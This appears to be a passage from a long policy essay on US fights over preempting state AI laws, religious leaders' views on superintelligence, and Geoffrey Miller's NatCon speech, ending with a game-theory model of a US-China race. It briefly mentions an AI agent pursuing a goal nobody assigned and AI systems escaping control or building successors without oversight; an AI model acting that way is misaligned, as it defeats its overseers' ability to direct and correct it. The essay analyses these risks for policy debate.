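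Loss of control over AI hardly came up in the fight over the ban. Neither the governors' letter nor Blackburn's floor speech mentions it or superintelligence. In a passage that Texas Scorecard quotes, Paxton's letter refers to an "imminent AI revolution", but she used the phrase to ask for flexibility in making policy, not to warn about losing control. The governors predicted that AI would "rebuild how we as a people function in profound and fundamental ways", but concluded only that basic rules on safety and fairness should not have to wait ten years.

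Some AI-safety advocates took part, but they mostly used their allies' arguments. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told The Texas Tribune (2025) that states had a "compelling interest" in protecting their citizens and could try out laws that Congress might later copy. His group also prepared a paid campaign to remind voters that conservative politicians, including Cruz, had once voiced alarm about AI.

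They had good reason to help, even if nobody was talking about their main concern. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law that September, requires AI developers to report loss-of-control incidents. The moratorium would have suspended this kind of law because it places duties only on AI developers. Opponents of the moratorium who had talked about child pornography and country singers had also preserved states' ability to pass laws against catastrophe.

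In November Paxton led 16 state senators, nine Republicans and seven Democrats, in a second letter to Cruz and Cornyn, who faced another proposal for a moratorium. This time the senators warned of rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, and of cyberattacks by foreign powers, according to Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws*. They also repeated the passage about child pornography and privacy almost word for word, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump’s order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Paxton, a Republican, had added the researchers' argument to her earlier reasons, but she was not asking for a ban on superintelligence.

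### The case for a single set of rules

A company usually offers the same AI model in every state and cannot easily train a separate one for each. If one large state regulates how developers build models, it may in effect regulate them for everyone, including people who never voted for its legislature. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, told Fortune that "AI doesn't understand state borders", so Congress should use its constitutional power over interstate commerce.

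State laws can also contradict one another. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave an example at a Washington panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws require a company to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. A large company can hire lawyers to work out a solution, but Schruers said a small one may stop offering its service in that state.

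Supporters tied these costs to competition with China. They argued that if American firms spent time on compliance while Chinese firms did not, the United States could lose its lead and gain little safety, because the most powerful systems would then come from a country that American states cannot regulate. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the whole One Big Beautiful Bill "non-negotiable for our national security" and praised it for ending "the chaos of 50 different state laws" on AI. Cruz added that light regulation had served the country well with earlier technologies.

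The numbers behind this case are weaker than the reasoning. In November 2025 the CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but legislatures enacted only 131 of them.

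A more serious problem is that the moratorium did not contain the national rules its supporters said they wanted. Lutnick praised "a single national standard for AI", but the clause set no standard. It would have stopped the states from regulating AI and put nothing in place of their laws until Congress acted. Blackburn thought that might take a long time, because Congress had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology". This would not bother someone who believes that AI needs few rules of any kind, and Cruz's defence of the clause was close to that view. But it would matter to anyone who wants national rules, because a ten-year moratorium would have removed much of the pressure on Congress to write them.

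The argument about small firms also barely applies to the laws that AI-safety advocates care about most. A 2026 Utah bill, for example, would not have forced any start-up to leave the state. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which is very expensive, and it reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year.

But supporters of national rules have a good argument, which applies more to loss of control than to child safety. A system that escapes its makers' control in California is just as dangerous in Texas. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, conceded this when he told the same panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while the states kept children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. People who fear superintelligence defend state laws as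 a second-best option because Congress has passed nothing better.

### The executive order, the states and the next Congress

Supporters of the moratorium tried again in November 2025 through the annual defence bill, which Congress always has to pass, but the moratorium again failed to become law. Raga Justin of Bloomberg Government named Sanders, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida among the Republican governors who resisted. Democrats had more say than in June because the defence bill needed some of their votes. Senators Markey and Warren reminded colleagues that they had "direct control" over the outcome and urged them not to give the companies "a multi-year holiday from state oversight". The Office of Representative Matsui (2025) published a similar letter from House members, who also opposed the executive order that Trump was planning.

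DeSantis, a Republican, had not signed the governors' letter in June. He later backed an AI Bill of Rights for Florida, and his administration formed a partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter and was one of the best-known groups warning about loss of control over AI. DeSantis does not necessarily share the institute's wish to prohibit superintelligence, because a state can give residents rights against AI companies without limiting how capable their models become.

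On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also used broadband money as leverage, as Cruz had, by making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their grants not needed for building networks. Texas lawmakers from both parties objected, Route Fifty reported. The order could only start lawsuits and withhold money. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, as Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, pointed out within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

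It still gave the White House a policy it could try to persuade states to follow, including Republican ones. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee had passed it without dissent when, on 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". The bill then died in the senate. The governors had defended states' right to write such laws in general terms, but a Republican legislature gave way when the administration opposed a particular bill. Fiefia still won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator in June, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports, although many things affect a local primary.

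On 20 March 2026, the White House released a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework at least answered the complaint that the moratorium had offered no federal rules. Butler's group called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed another way to override state AI laws. Under its draft policy statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid where it "conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", even if Congress had never said so. Lawyers call this implied preemption. Butler's group replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

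The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which might have provided the test case. But in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law that the CCIA had asked him to veto. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

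The leading bill in Congress started as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would override state AI laws for three years. One safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, who said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", was one of them.

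Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It applies only to developers above the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and it would stop states from placing new duties on them in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and apply their general laws. This almost reverses the fight of 2025, because the issues that had moved Blackburn, Paxton and the governors would mostly stay with the states, and the laws at risk would be those written to address catastrophic risks. A coalition that formed around children and states' rights has less reason to fight over audits of the largest models, so its response to this bill will show how much its members care about losing control of AI.

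Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 2026, and on 19 November Trahan proposed limiting the override to state laws less protective than the federal one. She also wants disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, a process that many AI-safety advocates consider the most likely way to lose control of AI. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. By early December she had published a summary but not the full text, which will have to specify who decides whether a state's law is more protective than the federal one.

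## What churches and religious leaders said

Clergy also opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2025 the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to congressional leaders of both parties asking them to reject it. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* bases the same demand on the doctrine that people, not machines, bear the image of God, so technology must serve human dignity. The association thought AI raised urgent questions about consent, truth, work, justice and the common good, but it did not list loss of control. Other believers add different premises to the same doctrine and conclude that superintelligence should be banned, or that people have a duty to build more AI.

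### God's image, idols and work

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* sets out the religious arguments at much greater length than the American letters. The Vatican's doctrine department and its culture and education department issued the note in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. They wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops.

The evangelical belief that God gave humans a special place counts against superintelligence only if a machine better than people at most mental work would take that place from them. Catholic teaching gives a reason to doubt that it would. The Vatican holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, citing the examples of an unborn child, an unconscious person and an old person who is suffering. If people who cannot reason at all have full dignity, nobody loses dignity when a machine reasons better. On this reading, the doctrine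 condemns valuing people by the work they can do, which an employer could do with software far less capable than superintelligence.

A believer can repair the argument by basing humanity's special place on a task instead of an ability. In Genesis, God puts people on the earth to "till" and "keep" it, and the Vatican calls this a unique human role. A superintelligence that ran the economy and the government would take over that role, even if it treated people kindly. On this version of the argument, it would be wrong to let any superintelligence govern people, even if engineers proved it safe. The two Vatican departments do not go that far, although they observe that humanity is in some cases "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines.

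The argument from idolatry is that scripture forbids people to put something they have made in the place of God. The Vatican fears that people who have drifted away from religion will turn to AI for meaning, and thinks it may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seems to. These people would really be worshipping humanity, since humans designed AI and trained it on human writing. The argument therefore condemns a way of using AI, at any level of capability. A lonely man who asks a chatbot what his life is for may already be committing this sin, but a superintelligence would not be an idol if everybody treated it as equipment.

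Joe Allen accuses the builders of superintelligence of blasphemy, and some church leaders have said similar things. Business Report (2025) quotes a January 2024 warning from Pope Francis about "the primordial temptation to become like God without God". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical minister who heads the Congress of Christian Leaders, agreed and said it was perilous for individuals to assume "godlike powers, to make decisions for the rest of us". A democratic vote might resolve Moore's objection that a few people are deciding for everyone, but it would not resolve Francis's objection, which was about pride.

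The third argument concerns work. Catholic teaching values work for more than its income, because people also grow, form relationships and share responsibility for the world through it. The Vatican concludes that technological progress should not aim to replace human work more and more. This condemns only a use of AI, and the Vatican welcomes systems that make workers more productive or free them for more inventive tasks. However, a company that had spent a fortune on building a superintelligence would almost certainly use it to do work that people are now paid for. The religious argument depends on the same forecast as the secular objection about jobs, but it rules out the usual secular remedy of taxing the machines' owners and sharing out the money.

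The Vatican also argues that AI can imitate empathy but cannot feel it, so a person who replaces friends, or God, with a chatbot ends up with "a lifeless image". It adds that children who get used to giving orders to a chatbot may come to see their teachers as dispensers of information. Like the objection about harm to children, this argument supports rules on chatbots but not a ban on superintelligence.

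### The Vatican on losing control

*Antiqua et Nova* also discussed the researchers' warning, some months before *War Room* and the American ministers brought it to a wider religious audience. The Vatican noted that many researchers hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), that some expect superintelligence to follow, and that others fear these systems could "eclipse the human person". It acknowledged that AI models may become harder to control as they get better at learning independently.

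Its account of the mechanism differs from that of the researchers at MIRI. The two departments write that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". If that were right, a developer could prevent most of the danger by choosing goals carefully. But the agent in the coin experiment pursued a goal nobody had assigned to it.

The Vatican discusses existential risk as part of its discussion of war. It argues that machines able to kill on their own are only a small step from machines able to destroy on a vast scale, a danger that "demands serious attention". But in the next paragraph it calls malicious people who misuse AI the "more immediate and pressing concern". It repeats Francis's demand for a ban on weapons that choose and attack their own targets, but does not ask for a ban on superintelligence. It also calls for a clear stand against every application of technology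 that "inherently" threatens human life and dignity. A Catholic who accepts MIRI's argument could reasonably count superintelligence among those applications, though the text itself does not.

### The ministers' letter to Trump

On 21 May 2025, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez published *Christianity in the Age of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), an open letter to Trump. Both men had access to the president's circle. According to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign and founded a public relations firm, and Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at the 2017 inauguration. Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders behind the letter when it came out. The list later grew to 32 names, including Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of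 God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and one member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, for whom the list gives no church office.

The ministers told Trump that Divine Providence had made him the world's leader in time to guide AI. They asked for an advisory council, or an existing agency in the same role, where people of faith and ethicists would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They did not ask for licences, audits or any limit on what companies may train.

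On the contest with other countries, the ministers wrote, "There is no alternative. We must win." They also said that victory must not come at any cost, and that the country should not build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". These demands are consistent only if winning means having the best tools. Perrigo reports that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first, and the ministers could not want him to win that race while refusing to build AGI. However, their wording would permit a smarter-than-human machine that somebody did know how to control, so the letter condemns the careless development of superintelligence.

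The letter's theology is thin. The signatories say that creating an intelligence beyond human capabilities raises "profound theological and ethical questions", but they do not answer them. They also claim that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary, which is doubtful even for their own tradition. In Genesis, hard toil is a punishment for sin, although Adam has a garden to look after before he sins. The Vatican's argument about work relies on Adam's work in the garden and is more careful than the letter's.

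### Moore and Kim on the prohibition

Five months later Moore signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Moore's comment on signing, which begins by repeating, almost word for word, the May letter's sentence about curing diseases and avoiding uncontrollable machines. Moore then adds that creating superintelligent machines is "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary".

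His positions in May and October are compatible, and they seem different mostly because he was answering different questions. In May he was advising a president on AI as a whole, and he wanted its development to go faster. In October the question was only about superintelligence, which he had already said the country should not build unless someone could control it.

But Moore did change his position in two ways. He went from requesting a council to supporting a prohibition, and he called superintelligence "immoral" after earlier leaving the ethical question open. He did not say whether he thinks it is immoral because it is dangerous or would be immoral even if it were safe. If he means the second, his view is stricter than the text he signed, because no scientific consensus could make an immoral project acceptable. He did not explain in either the letter or the comment what the United States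 should do if China built superintelligence first, although that is the first thing the White House would ask him.

Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also signed, with a milder comment. According to Hardin, Kim warned against racing to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" and against rushing to build machines "we cannot control". He worried that haste would undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering. His comment does not condemn superintelligence itself and is consistent with support for developing it slowly under strict supervision. Kim did not sign the May letter, and his association's statement against the moratorium dealt with other matters, so neither text shows whether his view of superintelligence had changed.

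### Pope Leo XIV and the call to disarm AI

Leo XIV made AI a theme from the first weeks of his papacy in May 2025. He spoke of a new industrial revolution and of the need to defend "human dignity, justice and labor". He took his name partly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* dealt with the condition of workers in the first industrial revolution. An encyclical is a teaching letter from the pope himself and carries more authority than a note from his departments. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced Leo's first encyclical on 25 May 2026. He had signed it ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

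The encyclical, which is nearly 43,000 words long, applies much of Catholic social teaching to AI. According to First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, it mainly criticizes what Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", in which efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. Leo calls for regulation, rejects transhumanism with some qualifications and opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in war. He does not discuss AGI or superintelligence.

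AI-safety advocates disagreed about how much that omission matters. In *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, Levin stresses Leo's demand that AI "needs to be disarmed" and interprets it as a rejection of arms-race thinking in general and as direct support for international work on AGI safety. This reading has some merit, because a worldwide ban on superintelligence would require rival governments to stop racing, and a pope who tells them to stop helps that cause more than ministers who insist that America must win. Yet at the launch Leo compared AI with nuclear energy, which "must be at the service of all". Countries build reactors under inspection, so the comparison supports shared control more than prohibition.

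In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises the pope's silence on existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence. He considers this a worse flaw than Leo's treatment of work, which he finds superficial. He complains that the pope never properly asks whether society should organise itself around wage labour once machines could free people from it, but he would readily forgive that omission for the sake of an alliance against the large technology companies. Häggström regards freedom from wage labour as a possible benefit of AI, whereas the Vatican counts the replacement of human work among its harms.

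Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* compares the encyclical unfavourably with *Antiqua et Nova*, which did discuss AGI and catastrophic risk. It suggests that the head of an AI laboratory would not much mind lectures on data sovereignty and water consumption. The comparison is fair as far as the wording goes, but the encyclical does not withdraw the Vatican's earlier statements by omitting these subjects. Catholics who want to cite their church on loss of control can still use *Antiqua et Nova*, as well as the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican. Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* quotes the commission's warning that AGI could have consequences that "risk escaping human control" where people have consciously weakened or abandoned parts of their own intelligence. Compact calls this the first substantial mention of AGI in Church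 teaching, although *Antiqua et Nova* had described AGI in two places.

The commission's warning is closer to the slow loss of control in the Singapore Consensus than to MIRI's scenario. The problem begins when people stop exercising their own judgement, which can happen without a machine resisting anyone. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, has been more direct. He wrote in Transformer that the development of superintelligence "cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight", and he signed the call for a prohibition. In that sentence he, like Kim, does not say what should happen once the oversight exists.

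### How safety groups worked with the clergy

The Future of Life Institute was involved in the ministers' letter of May 2025. Its representatives shared the text with journalists, according to Perrigo, who saw this as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI-safety groups. The institute hosts the letter on its website and collects further signatures there, including from leaders of other faiths who agree "in solidarity". It also funded the project Religious Voices and Responsible AI. When it launched the call for a prohibition in October, it listed Moore, Kim and Benanti among the notable signatories.

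Faith leaders also signed a letter in November 2025 opposing a moratorium on state AI laws in the annual defence bill. The letter is hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which lobbies for AI regulation. Its opening repeats the Logos & Sofia coalition's June letter nearly word for word, including the remark that this was a pivotal moment for "our moral imagination". Coalitions often reuse their letters, and the repetition suggests an organised campaign more than new concern in the churches.

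It is harder to tell whether the safety groups supplied the ideas. The ministers distinguish useful tools from uncontrollable machines, as the institute does. Hardin, the institute's press contact, says the prohibition's signatories want "controllable AI tools" for particular problems in health, energy and education. But the institute would not choose "We must win" as its own slogan. Max Tegmark, its president, promoted the prohibition by saying that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The ministers may have written the patriotic passages and accepted help with the technical ones, or someone may have included the patriotic passages because they thought Trump would not read the letter otherwise.

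Some church leaders had been worrying about AI for years. In April 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, released an evangelical statement on AI. Christianity Today (2019) reported that the policy arm's president, Russell Moore (not Johnnie Moore), said no other issues kept him awake at night like those around technology and AI. He wanted churches to insist that people use AI in ways consistent with human dignity, since God had created everyone in his image. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report on the site of the American Catholic bishops, traces the Vatican's contacts with Silicon Valley back further, almost a decade, to the "Minerva Dialogues" between church leaders and executives from companies such as Google and LinkedIn. Safety organisations found clergy who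 already had a doctrine about human dignity and an interest in AI. The organisations warned them about superintelligence and, by October 2025, were proposing a specific remedy.

### The religious case for AI

The case for building AI begins with the same chapters of Genesis. If God gave people intelligence and told them to cultivate the earth, inventing things is part of their calling. The Vatican describes science and technology as a way of working with God to perfect creation, and says technological progress belongs to God's plan. It expects AI to help doctors with diagnosis, bring care to isolated patients, support students who lack other help and give early warning of public health emergencies. The ministers who wrote to Trump say that Christian scientists and teachers started the first hospitals and universities in many countries, and that they themselves use the latest technology to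 reach "countless millions" online.

This becomes an argument against delay if we add that Christians have a duty to relieve suffering when they can. If AI would cure diseases sooner, people will die while governments hold it back, and those who asked for the delay share responsibility for the deaths. The tech right makes the same argument without mentioning God, but it should trouble believers at least as much as anyone else.

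Whether the duty extends to superintelligence depends on what narrower systems can achieve. Johnnie Moore calls superintelligence unnecessary because tools can cure diseases and solve practical problems. He offers no evidence that tools would cure as many diseases as a superintelligence could, and nobody is in a position to know. A believer could accept forgoing any additional benefits of superintelligence, since the Vatican teaches that people must judge the means as well as the ends and that not every technological advance is real progress. Moore, however, writes as though there were no such benefits to forgo.

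### Does the alarm describe the technology?

UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) borrows the term "criti-hype" from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, who uses it for dire warnings that also promote the technology they warn about. UnHerd complains that the people selling AI have largely defined the debate about it, including the criticism. Daron Acemoglu raised much the same objection to the industry's own predictions of superintelligence. The objection applies especially to clergy, who have to rely on others for their facts about AI.

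The ministers' letter is easy to criticise. It cites hundreds of researchers to show that AI is dangerous, but the individuals it names are "our friend Elon Musk", who owns an AI company; Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft; and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Vatican invited Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to speak at the launch of Leo's encyclical. A sceptic could say that some church leaders believed the industry when it told them it was building something like a god, and objected only to the plan to build it.

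This charge largely doesn't apply to Leo, whom UnHerd praises for denying that the technology has intelligence in the human sense. The two Vatican departments had already gone further in 2025, calling AI "a pale reflection of humanity" and arguing that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would only be performing functions. The charge doesn't undermine their argument from idolatry either, because the golden calf in Exodus had no powers and the Israelites still sinned by worshipping it.

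A church can also make the opposite mistake of treating a machine as harmless because it does not really think. Stockfish does not understand chess in the Vatican's sense, but it beats every human player. MIRI's researchers could accept everything the Vatican says about souls, bodies and empathy, because their argument is about what a system does when people get in its way. The Vatican's claims don't weaken the argument about work either, since an employer can replace a clerk with software that does not understand the letters it writes.

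## Geoffrey Miller's speech to national conservatives

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, told the fifth National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) in Washington that superintelligence would be a false god. Miller is agnostic, and his audience was mostly Christian. He had worked on neural networks and robots as a young researcher and had been active among effective altruists and rationalists for years, but he introduced himself as "a conservative, a patriot, and a parent". He wrote on LessWrong that he went because most people who campaign on AI safety lean left and were ignoring possible allies in the party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

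NatCon was a sensible place to look for them. National conservatism is a movement built on nation, tradition and religion, and J.D. Vance rose partly through speeches at its conferences. Miller said about 1,200 people had registered, including many administration staff. The speakers included the director of national intelligence and the White House budget director. But according to The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms* (2025), many of the main speeches drew perhaps 200 people to a hall with about 1,000 seats.

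### Five things superintelligence would ruin

Miller called his talk "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything" and covered five things national conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. On survival, he summarized MIRI's argument that developers could not predict or control a superintelligence.

Miller then moved on from extinction, saying that many listeners "seem weirdly unconcerned" about it because they find it speculative or distant. He said he would spend the rest of the talk on what happens "if we survive to enjoy the AI industry's best-case scenario".

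That made the speech more concrete, but it also changed who does the harm. If a superintelligence kills everyone, its owners have lost control of it, whereas in the industry's best case they stay in charge. Miller objects to how they would use their power and what their customers would become.

Miller began his remarks on education with cheating, which he said millions of students do with AI "every day, in every class". He has gone back to pencil-and-paper tests. He accepted that superintelligent tutors could explain anything well, but asked who would choose their values. He expected AI companies to teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values". Both problems could be addressed without stopping the development of superintelligence. A school could return to paper tests to deal with cheating, and a church could train a tutor to teach its own values.

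Miller spent more of the speech on work than on any other subject. Economists often say that new technology destroys some jobs and creates others. Miller replied that a machine able to learn any job a person can, and learn it faster, would take the new jobs too. A better argument from economists than the one he mocked is that if computing power stays scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people, even if machines could do that work better. But Miller also expected superintelligences to multiply into the billions, which would remove the scarcity. Even if people still had jobs, they might not earn enough to live on.

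He then questioned the welfare payments that are supposed to replace wages. The companies may promise to pay the taxes to fund them, he said, "But for how long? For generations? Forever?" This is the best passage in the speech, and a socialist could make the same argument. Workers today can withhold their labour, but a LessWrong commenter asked whether the unemployed would "strike with the jobs they don't have". Miller added a conservative complaint, that husbands would stop being breadwinners and every mother would become a "welfare queen". Someone who doesn't think a family needs a male breadwinner can still worry about depending for ever on a few companies' goodwill.

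Miller also discussed marriage, describing AI partners so attentive that no human could compete with them. But people already form attachments to chatbots, and a legislature could restrict those products without deciding what to do about superintelligence. He disclosed that he advises Keeper, a start-up that uses AI to match people who want marriage and children, and said it relies on narrow AI and is not trying to build superintelligence. This role gives him a commercial interest in the subject, but it also helps his case by showing that he does not oppose all AI.

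Miller ended with religion. He said that most American AI developers are "liberal Bay Area atheists" who have replaced God with a faith in machines, and that they speak of summoning a "sand-god", since silicon comes from sand. He said the machine would have no true divinity and save no souls, but might tell people to have no other gods before it. Joe Allen, speaking as a believer, had made much the same charge on *War Room*. Some of the industry's investors are also believers. Mother Jones (2026) describes Christians in technology who say their faith obliges them to embrace technology because progress is a moral good in itself.

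A reader on an effective altruist forum asked Miller whether he opposed transhumanism and atheism, and suggested that it was manipulative to talk as if he did when he didn't. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and had no objection to "modest, gradual" genetic selection of healthier or smarter children. He objected to replacing humanity with machines. Many people at NatCon would have objected to far less drastic changes.

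### Miller's figures

Miller told the audience that "every single CEO of a major AI company" had warned of serious extinction risks, and named Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Those four had given such warnings, but "every" was an overstatement, because nobody from Meta's leadership had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

He also said that p(doom) is at least 20 per cent among most AI safety experts, and well over 50 per cent for many, including him. He cited no survey. Even if the figure is right, people who fear a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of preventing one, so a high average among them is weak evidence about the risk. Miller compared AI development to Russian roulette in which experts disagree only about whether the revolver holds one round or five. Some experts' estimates fall below that range. One round in six is a 17 per cent chance of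 death, while Geoffrey Hinton's more cautious figure is 10 per cent and Yann LeCun dismisses the risk.

A forum user called Arepo challenged Miller's related claim that people's p(doom) rises the more they know about AI. Arepo argued that thousands of people build these systems for a living and would be unlikely to continue if knowledge reliably led to despair. Miller conceded that he should have said "the more you know about AI risks and AI safety", and added that the builders have strong incentives not to learn about the dangers. Arepo replied that the worry may come before the knowledge, because people who are already worried read more about the risk, and Miller had no data to rule that out.

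Some of his other figures are more plausible. He said that reading a large model's connections aloud would take 130,000 years, or about four seconds for each of a trillion numbers, nonstop. His estimate of $20 trillion a year for universal welfare comes to nearly $60,000 for every American, which is a comfortable income, and equals about two-thirds of the country's 2025 GDP. He said the industry's lobbyists were spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" in Washington, but the $200 million that Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and others had pledged the month before was for political funds, not lobbyists.

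### Immigrants and apostates

Miller compared superintelligences with immigrants to explain the threat to jobs. He said the administration wanted strong borders against foreigners, yet was "giddy with delight" about companies growing alien minds in American data centres. These minds would not assimilate, marry or go to church, he said, but "they will take our jobs." He told anyone worried about "immigrants out-breeding our native populations" to wait and see how fast software can copy itself.

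Miller's comparison of AI workers to immigrants is useful for showing that the supply of AI workers could grow much faster than any human population, but it is otherwise misleading. Immigrants spend their wages, pay taxes and raise children who grow up American, so they create work as well as doing it. They are also people, and the comparison only alarms listeners who already think of them as an invasion. Others will probably stop listening, including many of the left-wing opponents of superintelligence whose support a ban would need.

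The comparison with immigration also points to the wrong remedy. Countries control immigration by choosing whom to admit, and they often ask newcomers to adopt national values. If the objection to superintelligence is that it won't be American or Christian, a company can offer to train a system that is. But Miller wanted all development of superintelligence to end, regardless of the values a system expresses.

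Miller proposed shutting down the development of superintelligence everywhere, through strict regulation, treaties and aggressive enforcement. He also wanted conservatives to call superintelligence "Evil" and to "stigmatize and ostracize" anyone trying to build it. He said they should treat developers as traitors to the species and the nation, as a danger to children, and as "apostates to our faith". The last charge is odd because an apostate gives up a faith, and by Miller's account most of these developers never had one.

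Miller later wrote on LessWrong that regulation and treaties aren't enough, and that moral stigma is "the main lever of social power that we have". He has a point, since AI companies depend on a fairly small number of talented people who could earn a living elsewhere, and shame could make hiring them harder. But shame works best on people with a conscience, and if the careful researchers leave while the reckless ones stay, the companies could become more dangerous without slowing down much. Secular engineers in San Francisco also may not care if national conservatives call them evil, and it might even raise their standing with their friends.

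Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI and also spoke at NatCon, told Tina Nguyen of The Verge that people on the right could have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not if their real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". In *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, Nguyen describes him as one of the few optimists at the conference.

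### A race off a cliff

Miller expected the audience to ask whether China would build superintelligence if America didn't. He answered that the two countries are "racing off a cliff", not up a mountain towards world power. He said that once both realise this, they can easily agree to stop, and neither would be tempted to cheat because secretly building a superintelligence would be suicide.

Miller called this game theory but did not write the game out. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to stop or to race. The first number in each cell below is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Most people who favour racing have something like this in mind:

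| Winning pays | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China stops, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. A treaty would help them, but each would want to break it.

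Miller thinks the payoffs look like this:

| Any winner loses | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **United States races** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If either country builds a superintelligence, everyone loses everything. It would be irrational for a country to race if it expects its rival to stop, so an agreement to stop is stable, as Miller said. But a country that expects its rival to race loses everything whether or not it races too, so it has no reason to hold back. Two governments that each expect the other to race could therefore both race to disaster.

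Real governments are unlikely to be certain which table applies. A government might believe that a superintelligence would destroy everyone with probability p, and that otherwise the first table applies. If its rival stops, it can stop as well and get 3, or race alone and expect 4 × (1 − p). Stopping is better only if p is above one quarter. With these payoffs, a government that shared Miller's p(doom) of over 50 per cent would stop if its rival did, but one that shared Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent would race. The threshold is lower if peace is worth nearly as much as victory, and higher if victory is worth far more.

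Both governments have to pass this test. If Washington puts p at one half and Beijing puts it at one tenth, Beijing's expected payoff from racing alone is 3.6, so it will race. Knowing this, Washington does better to race too, unless it considers catastrophe certain. Each government must therefore put p high enough and believe that the other does too.

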